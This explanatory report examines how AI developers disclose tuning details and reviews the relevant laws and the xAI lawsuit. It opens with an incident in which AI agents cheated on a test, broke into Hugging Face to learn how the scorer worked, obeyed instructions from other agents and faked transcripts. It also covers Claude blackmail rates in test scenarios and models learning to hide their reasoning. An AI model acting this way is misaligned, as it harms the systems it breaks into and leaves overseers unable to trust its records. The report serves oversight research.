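Transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought showed that they had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as solutions to the test. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This changed the explanation in early reports, which said the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

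To find out why the models behaved like this, investigators would have to examine how they were trained. On 28 July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a framework for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. The answers may be less alarming than the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who have looked closely at worrying model behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

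The day after METR published its framework, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their access was generous in some respects but did not include the training data.

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to HPIM; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
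| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

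METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the company invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. They agreed to answer seven questions, none about how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also removed from their report some information about how it had trained and used HPIM, to protect its intellectual property.

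One of the researchers the investigators consulted mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed instructions from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope. If the agents cooperated mainly because the test had given them impossible tasks, OpenAI could fix the test, but if they had learned in training to accept assignments from any agent that asked, fixing the test might not prevent the same behavior on other tasks.

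The training record also contained a warning two months before the attack. OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company has since increased its monitoring of agents in training, including their chains of thought.

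Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident. This is right for HPIM, because OpenAI never intended to release it, so no pre-release test would have taken place. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had made the general point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

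The claim is too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, because testing the finished model did reveal that it was inclined to cheat. METR published an evaluation of the model on 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents set up their message board. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The testing did not reveal where the inclination came from, or that hundreds of agents would cheat together.

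Anthropic has offered METR more time to investigate the company's own incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet during security tests meant to be simulations. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

### Where the record falls short

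An inspector can have all the training data and still not see what is wrong with it. For example, one of the models that Minder and colleagues studied had learned its preference for cats only from lists of numbers.

The automated searches METR proposes could miss a harmful tendency that a model picked up in a similar way, because a classifier might approve each example in a dataset whose combined effect is harmful. A sensible precaution is to read the data and also test checkpoints from before and after the model trains on it.

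Records can also be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. These were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

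Sometimes the cause of a behaviour lies outside tuning. Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of relevant test scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic first suspected that its post-training methods reinforced the behaviour. It now believes that the pretrained model already had the tendency and that tuning failed to suppress it. Anthropic began with the wrong explanation even though it had complete records. An outside inspector with the entire tuning record but not the pretrained model could easily make the same mistake.

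## What should developers disclose about tuning, and to whom?

In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess and manage the risks of their models, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). They also promised to share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

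The rule is sensible, but it leaves each company to weigh the public's benefit against its own losses. Researchers have made more specific proposals, which differ in how much developers would disclose and to whom.

### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed list for preference tuning comes from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They would have companies that use RLHF for high-stakes applications explain:

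- how they selected and trained annotators, and how they checked the quality and consistency of the work
- how they picked the examples for annotators to judge, and what form the judgements took
- how they turned the judgements into a reward model, including what they did when annotators disagreed
- what tests of the reward model and the tuned model found
- which failures they expect, and how they plan to detect and correct them.

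The question about disagreement sounds like a technicality, but the answer can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. In the flattery example from the first section, 60 per cent of annotators preferred praise for a weak business plan, which put praise 0.41 ahead of criticism in the reward model's scores. That assumed the company counted every vote. Suppose it instead showed each pair of answers to five annotators and recorded only the majority's choice. If each annotator independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing praise, at least three of the five will do so with probability

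0.6⁵ + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² ≈ 0.68

The reward model now learns from odds of about 2.15 instead of 1.5, which widens the gap in scores from 0.41 to 0.77. With β at 5, a model that initially praised such plans 20 per cent of the time would end up praising them 92 per cent of the time. If the company had counted every vote, the figure would be 65 per cent. The company could tell an inspector about the majority rule in one sentence, and a rival would gain almost nothing from reading it.

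Casper, Davies and colleagues compiled their list before reasoning models appeared, and it has no item for distillation, training environments or chains of thought. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission has asked OpenAI similar questions, but only after problems with ChatGPT.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a report in which a developer lists the measures that make up the reward, and explains why it chose them and how it set their relative importance. The developer also lists measures that it monitors but doesn't reward, along with any known cases of reward hacking. A report like this on GPT-4o's April 2025 update would have mentioned the new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some of the answers would be hard to publish, though. The template includes a question about "engineering tricks" that have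 a surprisingly strong effect on performance, and rivals would probably be most interested in that answer.

Other proposals have a wider scope. In June 2025, METR set out its views on what companies should share about frontier AI risks. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft guide to reporting AI's effects on a business and on society. It comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups. The guide covers board oversight, strategy, risk management and targets, but includes almost nothing on how a company trains its models. An investor might learn from such a report which director is responsible for AI, but not that the company had started using thumbs-up clicks as a reward in training.

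*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that companies use for their own research and engineering. Two of its proposed questions concern tuning: what share of the changes to a company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether an internal model is related to a public one by distillation or fine-tuning. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for covering internal models, since nearly all the agents involved ran on one.

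### Changes after release

A description written at launch goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Gilbert and colleagues therefore end each Reward Report with a maintenance section, where the developer commits to a schedule for revising the report and names events that would trigger an earlier revision, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. The developer also logs what it changed, when and why. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after deployment.

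Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report with help from the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. The report raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead the company to take it offline. Descriptions of the model and its data at launch contained less information about either.

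The proposals also differ on timing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) suggest reporting every quarter or with each new model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. A quarterly report would have come too late to warn anyone about the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. A report triggered by the change could have come in time, but only if OpenAI had recognised it as significant.

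One option Charnock, Moreno and colleagues discuss is to trigger a report whenever a change undermines the developer's published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). A new reward for pleasing users probably wouldn't qualify, since safety cases for leading models tend to concern catastrophes. Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports. A plain log of every change to the rewards and data would avoid most of these problems, because nobody would have to decide in advance which changes matter. Developers need something like it anyway to work out why their models have changed.

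### Who should see what?

The table below applies the companies' own rule to individual parts of the tuning record. Entries that name a source paraphrase that source's view. The others are the author's judgement, based mainly on the cases in earlier sections.

| Item | Value to an inspector | Value to a rival | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | Medium, since it gives the aim and not the result | Toner: low | Toner: the public |
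| Selection, training and instruction of annotators | High | Medium | Casper, Davies and colleagues: the public, auditors or both |
| List of reward signals and the reasons for them | High | Low | Gilbert and colleagues: users and others affected |
| Exact weight of each reward signal | High | Medium | An auditor |
| Full datasets | High | Toner: high | An auditor |
| Checkpoints | High | Toner: high, if the rival gets the weights | Auditors and vetted researchers, who could query them without copying them |
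| Test results from each stage of tuning | High | Low | Davies and Bearman: the public, for tests of whether reasoning is faithful |
| Log of changes | High | Apollo Research: lower than the training data | Gilbert and colleagues: users, engineers and others affected |
| Use of internal models in training | Medium | Charnock, Moreno and colleagues: potentially high in detail, low in summary | Charnock, Moreno and colleagues: a summary for the public, details for regulators and trusted third parties |
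| Raw chains of thought | Davies and Bearman: high | Davies and Bearman: useful for training other models | Davies and Bearman: governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders |
| Whether training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought | High | Low | The public |

Developers could often publish a summary of an item and show the rest to an auditor. For example, they could say that they reward the model for users' approval without giving the reward's exact weight. They could also publish a graph of how often each checkpoint flatters people, which would be of little use to a rival without the checkpoints. Someone should check the public parts together before publication, as Google's warning about combining facts implies.

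Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure, such as to auditors and regulators, can't create public trust by itself, though voluntary commitments and recent laws already lean towards it. Its review of more than 150 documents on 13 organisations found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

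The case for publishing information is strongest when readers could act on it. A hospital that knew how often Apertus leaks confidential records could choose another model or keep the records out of the system prompt. Giving the results only to a regulator would not help the hospital make that choice. But the hospital and most members of the public would have little use for the model's training conversations.

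### Do developers train against the chain of thought?

Developers would seem to lose little by disclosing whether they trained against a model's chain of thought, which means giving its reasoning a lower score when they find something objectionable there. Inspectors need to know this because the model may stop writing down the objectionable thought but still act on it. In the flattery example, the model might become more honest, or it might praise the plan as before and leave the flaw out of its reasoning.

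OpenAI had found in its own research that models could learn to hide their thinking. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives that as the reason the company put no "direct optimization pressure" on those two models' chains of thought. OpenAI also told METR that there had been "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning.

Other companies had disclosed less by late 2025. In its long system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic discussed whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but not whether the company had trained against that reasoning. It addressed the training question for Sonnet 4.5 in its next system card, for Haiku 4.5, then left the question out of the one for Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI had made no statement about whether they trained against their models' reasoning.

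More recent disclosures include plenty of information about the reasoning itself. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning its reasoning has become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. They also quote Google DeepMind's assessment that the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon is "free of spontaneous obfuscation". These statements describe the finished models but don't establish how training contributed to the results.

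Critics also complain that careful wording can make statements about training misleading. A company might penalise reasoning that is rude or breaks its policies and still truthfully say that it applied no pressure to *hide* misaligned reasoning, because hiding was not the aim. The word "direct" is also ambiguous, since a company could put no reward on the chain of thought and still shape it through supervised examples, as in Apollo Research's scenario. Finding out whether a new safety technique teaches a model to conceal things takes considerable work, and until someone does that work, the company can honestly say that it knows of no such effect. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from OpenAI's statements, though none of this shows that the statements were misleading.

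A more useful disclosure would answer narrower questions:

- Could any program, person or model that supplied a reward see the chain of thought?
- If so, what did it reward or penalise, and in roughly what share of training?
- Did the supervised examples contain reasoning that someone had selected or rewritten, and for what purpose?
- How many times did staff change the training because of something they read in the model's reasoning?

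The answers would fit in a paragraph. A "yes" would not necessarily be damning, since some training on the chain of thought may be harmless, and readers could judge the particular case. If a company thought even these answers would help its rivals, it could give them to an outside organisation with no conflict of interest, which could then publish its conclusion.

Davies and Bearman are less hopeful. They recommend five indicators of whether chain-of-thought monitoring still works, but leave out training pressure. They say outsiders often can't verify what a company tells them about it, and they expect companies to refuse to disclose it because training details are commercially sensitive. They are right about verification, but their point about sensitivity is weaker for a short answer about training pressure, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each addressed the question at least once.

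One proposed indirect check is for developers to publish scores for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning from before and after post-training. One kind of test adds a hint to a question and, when the hint has clearly changed the answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Another rewords the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information. A fall in the scores would show that something in tuning had made the reasoning less trustworthy, but not which stage or reward was responsible. No leading developer publishes a full set of these tests.

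### Objections to disclosure

If developers must publish the problems they find in their models, they have a reason not to look for them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues take this objection seriously and suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which may make a company more willing to share its files. Confidentiality protects the company's reputation but also keeps the findings from customers. Another remedy would be to require developers to list the tests they ran, whatever the results. Readers could then at least see if a chatbot's list included no test for flattery.

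Honesty can hurt a company. OpenAI's report about GPT-6 Astra's reasoning drew criticism in the press and questions from a US senator. Davies and Bearman hope that such attention will encourage companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that shared reporting will reassure each company that its competitors are doing the same. But they accept that OpenAI's decision to release the model anyway suggests reputation may not be enough. A competitor might also conclude from this that it is safer to disclose less.

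Publishing scores also encourages developers to game them. To limit this, Davies and Bearman specify what developers should measure but leave the choice of test open. They would also publish several indicators together, so that a model would look suspicious if it had excellent scores for faithfulness but monitors kept missing its misbehaviour. But companies then choose different tests, and Davies and Bearman themselves complain that the lack of standard methods makes developers hard to compare.

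One indicator of readability rates a model's reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A developer could raise the rating by training the model to write more readable reasoning, but this would put pressure on the text that monitors rely on. The score would be much more informative if the developer also disclosed whether it had trained the model this way.

The burden on small firms is easier to reduce. Casper, Davies and colleagues limit their list to high-stakes uses, and Partnership on AI would adjust a company's disclosures to its size, complexity and exposure to AI. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up a reporting system rather than from later reports, but they have not estimated how much money or staff it would take. Writer and AI21 Labs scored high in the Transparency Index despite being far smaller than Google, which is some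 evidence that smaller firms can manage disclosure, though a small company without business customers might find the work harder to justify.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that test scores may help researchers but mean almost nothing to investors or policymakers. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it. They recommend deciding who will read a report and then including only what is material, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence those readers' decisions. This would keep a lot of padding out of company reports, but it works less well for an inspector, who may not know which detail matters until a model misbehaves. For example, nobody reading about GPT-4o before April 2025 would have had much reason to ask about thumbs-up buttons. Developers should therefore keep a fuller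 record than they publish, so that an inspector can consult it later.

The hardest objection to answer is that readers may have no way to check what a company tells them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues concede this, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false written statement against them. That is a reasonable deterrent against lying, but it does much less to prevent omissions, because a company that leaves the chain-of-thought question out of a system card has made no claim that anyone could later prove false.

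## What must developers disclose by law, and can they refuse by claiming a trade secret?

A company can leave awkward questions out of a voluntary report, but a law can require every developer to answer them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their models. These laws cover tuning only in part, because legislators wrote them mainly to address copyright, privacy or catastrophic risk. The EU's rules require the most detail about tuning, but developers give it to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

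### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. These developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep a more detailed file for the regulator.

The public summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. It covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, and sorts the data by source: public datasets, licensed material, websites, users and other AI models. In the flattery example from the first section, a reader could learn that the developer had trained on users' feedback, but not that the annotators' guidelines called for "warm and supportive" answers or how much the feedback counted in the reward.

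The regulator's file is much closer to a tuning record. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also describe how it adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. An honest developer of the flattering model would therefore report that it had rewarded users' approval, and explain why.

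Developers must keep this file up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can demand further information. If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, the Office can examine the model itself, through an interface or its source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. Everyone involved must protect any trade secrets they see.

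It is less clear how much detail the Office will insist on. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, with a sample answer about the training process. The sample's only sentence on post-training describes training the model on human preferences to align it with human values. A developer that wrote only this would tell the regulator less than OpenAI told the public about GPT-4o's flattery. The Act also doesn't list checkpoints or annotators' guidelines among the required contents, so the Office would have to know to ask for them.

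### What California and New York require

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train, test, validate or fine-tune a system. The law covers tuning data as well as pretraining data, but it doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

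*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve topics that the summary must address. They include who owns the datasets, how large they are, how they serve the system's purpose, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. A developer must also post a summary before releasing any update, including fine-tuning, that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it.

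If the law had been in force when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and OpenAI had considered the update substantial, the company would have had to post a summary before releasing it. The summary might have mentioned user feedback. But the law is about data, and none of its twelve topics requires a developer to list its reward signals, say how it weighs them or report how the resulting model performed in tests.

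Even when a required disclosure does concern tuning, it can be unhelpful. Developers must say whether they cleaned or processed their data, and why. A company that recorded only the majority's choice among its annotators could truthfully write that it "aggregated human judgements to improve consistency" without disclosing the majority rule, which made flattery much more common in the previous section's example.

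California's other main law, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest must also publish the framework they use to manage these risks. Computing power spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold for which models are covered, but developers don't have to explain what that training did. Their disclosures will mention tuning only if they present it as one of their precautions. The law doesn't cover problems such as a model flattering people about their business plans.

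Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

### What federal agencies can ask as customers

The US federal government has addressed tuning through its purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can show that their models qualify by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results, and officials are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

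The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance on what agencies should request. The basic package includes a usage policy, a summary of the model and instructions for users. An agency that needs more can ask about pre-training and post-training activities, among other subjects.

This is one of the few official U.S. documents that mention post-training by name, but its questions are limited to political slant and accuracy. The answers go to the agency buying the model, so the public may never see them.

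| Rule | What it covers about tuning | Who receives the answer | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Types and sources of tuning data | The public | The template limits the detail |
| EU documentation | Methods, design choices, reasons and aims | The AI Office, on request | The Office sees them but must keep them confidential |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of tuning data | The public | No exemption |
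| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | The public, with some reports to the state | The developer can redact them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing specific | The public, with some reports to the state | The developer can redact them |
| Federal purchasing guidance | Post-training activities, if an agency asks | The agency | Depends on the contract |

### What companies have published

Early results from the EU's public summary requirement were poor. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published in March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz graded five summaries, most of them from developers of open models. Four passed, with top marks for Switzerland's Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. They found no summary from OpenAI, Google, xAI or any other leading developer, although some had published a paragraph or two about training data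 elsewhere.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had all released newer models by the time of the survey. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year between August 2025, when the duty began, and August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing it. They also argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. This is a fair reply to complaints about workload but a weaker one to complaints about competition, because Apertus publishes its training data anyway and so had nothing to protect.

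California's law has at least led two of the largest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to post summaries. But OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from this which data went into which model or which data OpenAI used for tuning.

Enforcement of the EU rules began on 2 August 2026. That October, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still described early compliance with the European and Californian laws as "broad and vague at best". Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because a list of datasets shows what a company used but not why. People build datasets by trial and error, but the documentation they write afterwards tends to present the work as an orderly sequence of steps. Someone investigating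 a flattering model would most want to know what that account leaves out, such as whether staff noticed that flattering answers were scoring higher and decided not to change the guidelines.

### Three mistakes in disclosure laws

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Stanford, tries to explain why laws of this kind disappoint. It identifies three gaps: between a law's goals and the information it requires, between the duty to disclose and its enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in what developers do.

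They illustrate the first gap by matching each goal to the least information needed to achieve it. A person who wants to know whether a company trained on their private data needs a way to look up a particular document. No current law provides one, and a statement that the training data "includes personal information" wouldn't answer their question. An auditor who wants to know whether a dataset represents the public fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

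Shen and colleagues point out that even perfect information about training data may not predict how a model behaves, because a developer can correct for an unbalanced dataset by giving some examples more weight in training. They say that no transparency requirement covers such choices when the developer makes them in the training algorithm. The file that the EU requires for the AI Office arguably does cover them, since it has to explain design choices and what the model optimises for, but no public disclosure requirement does. Their survey also cites no existing AI law that requires a developer to name its data vendors, publish its contracts with them or disclose how much its annotators earn.

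American food labels, which campaigners for AI disclosure often cite as a model, illustrate the second gap. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later abandoned random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

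AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce. The law doesn't name an agency to check the summaries or set a standard format for comparing them. The state's attorney general would probably have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a missing summary as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 0.5 per cent of the price of a small annotation contract. The total could be large if the court instead counted violations another way, such as by the number of people affected. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

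Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up the difference. A plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law has to show that a company's failure to disclose cost them money, which is harder than showing that the company used their work. Honest disclosure can also be expensive, because it may give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. Shen and colleagues think a developer could rationally decide that a small penalty is cheaper.

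Someone also has to check whether a summary is true, which is hard to do from the finished model because it doesn't show how a company obtained its data or what the company paid the people who labelled it. The EU's combination of a public summary and a confidential file helps because the AI Office can compare the two.

The third gap is that even an accurate summary may change nothing. A company could truthfully report for years that it trains on users' feedback while its model keeps flattering them.

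### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It posted its own short summary the next day but said it feared the state would demand more. In January it asked a federal court to block enforcement against it while the case went on. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property, forces the company to speak, and is too vague to follow.

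The property argument starts from the definition of a trade secret. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals don't know them. It argues that if rivals learned it was using a source they lacked, they would buy the same data. It also describes how it protects this information, including through confidentiality agreements and access that expires when a project ends. The claim covers tuning data too, since xAI says in its motion that it refined its models with smaller, specially constructed datasets that require more human work.

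If the information is a trade secret, it is a kind of property, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Publishing a trade secret destroys it for good, and AB 2013 offers the owner no payment. xAI therefore concludes that California can't enforce the law against the company, at least where doing so would expose its secrets.

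The idea that a trade secret counts as property in this sense comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency test data so that it could sell its pesticides. For part of the 1970s, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for such data if the company marked it as a trade secret. A later law allowed the agency to disclose it. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under that guarantee could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted after the law changed could not, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency might disclose it. The Court left the statute in place because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government.

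According to an analysis in Lawfare, the Supreme Court has not heard another case about the taking of a trade secret since *Monsanto*, though it still cites that decision with approval. The precedent helps xAI establish that it has property the government could take. It also helps California, because it makes the outcome depend heavily on what a company could reasonably expect when it created or handed over the information.

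xAI's most ambitious claim would avoid that question. It argues that forced disclosure is a taking in itself, whatever the company expected, because the right to keep others out is the whole point of a secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument about a trade secret. Courts have mostly used it for physical property, such as land that the government takes for a road. xAI would also have to show that the summary reveals the secrets themselves, and hints about them would not be enough.

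### The three Penn Central factors

The more conventional claim is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that interferes with property so severely that the government should compensate the owner. Courts weigh three factors from the 1978 case *Penn Central v. New York City*: the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

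xAI argues that disclosure would harm it economically by letting rivals fill the gaps in their own training and copy its models. California can reply that a high-level summary reveals very little. In Hattingh's example, a company with a clever new method for filtering data could say that it filters its data without describing the method. How a company divides data between pretraining and post-training might also be a trade secret, but the law doesn't require anyone to reveal it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would ruin it.

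The dates somewhat support xAI's argument about its expectations. It began developing models in early 2023, a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law covers models released since January 2022. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but a company can't retroactively decline to release an old model there. Hattingh still thinks xAI should have seen regulation coming. California already required disclosure of the chemicals in products such as cleaners, cookware and pesticides, and there was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data for companies to rely on. The argument is also weaker for newer models, because a company that tunes one today knows about the law before it starts.

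The dispute over public purpose is the most relevant to tuning. xAI says that consumers care how a model performs and cannot use facts about its data, so only competitors would benefit from disclosure. It relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to publication of the ingredients in each brand of cigarette. The court said that a state must show "more than a possible beneficial effect" to justify destroying valuable secrets.

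Supporters of California's law give several reasons for disclosing information about training data. Hattingh mentions that researchers and journalists can use it to check for bias, gaps in a model's knowledge, overlap with test questions, and harmful text that someone may have planted. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so without information about the data. But Hattingh concedes that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of these purposes just as well as disclosure to the public.

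These arguments suggest how a court might treat a law specifically about tuning. Developers can more easily claim a trade secret in working instructions that a rival could follow than in a general description. Trade secret claims would therefore be an obstacle to a rule that made developers publish the exact weight of each reward signal, but probably not to one that made them say whether they reward users' approval.

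### How the courts have ruled so far

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out taking action against it, but found that the company had not shown it was likely to win on any of its arguments. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through the order claim by claim.

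The trade secret claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about the industry and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". A company has to do more than label a whole category of information secret. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not reject the claim for good, and xAI can return with specifics. Courts often let companies file confidential evidence under seal, so xAI might not have to make those details public.

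xAI did better with its argument about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews such a law depends on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a rule that fits it closely, and few laws survive. Commercial speech, which broadly means information about a product for people who might buy it, gets less protection. The state then has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

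Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between AI systems. The claim that no consumer could use the information "strained credulity", in PPC Land's account of the order. But Bernal wanted more evidence on whether the law requires more than it needs to, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. Bernal also found it too early to decide whether the law was too vague, and noted that xAI used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

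xAI appealed. Its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that facts which help consumers choose a model are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that laws which provide accurate information about a product deserve a relaxed standard of review.

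The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and it had not published a decision by 28 November. The rest of the case is on hold in the lower court, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

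The argument about speech could threaten a law about tuning more than it threatens AB 2013. xAI claimed that California was trying to influence models' output by exposing their training data. Bernal rejected this because nothing in the statute suggested such an aim. Annotators' guidelines, however, are instructions about what makes a good answer, including on politics and religion. A developer could argue with some force that they are editorial judgements, and that a state puts pressure on those judgements by requiring their publication. A law would probably be safer if it covered every kind of guideline and didn't single out political bias.

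### Laws that let the developer decide

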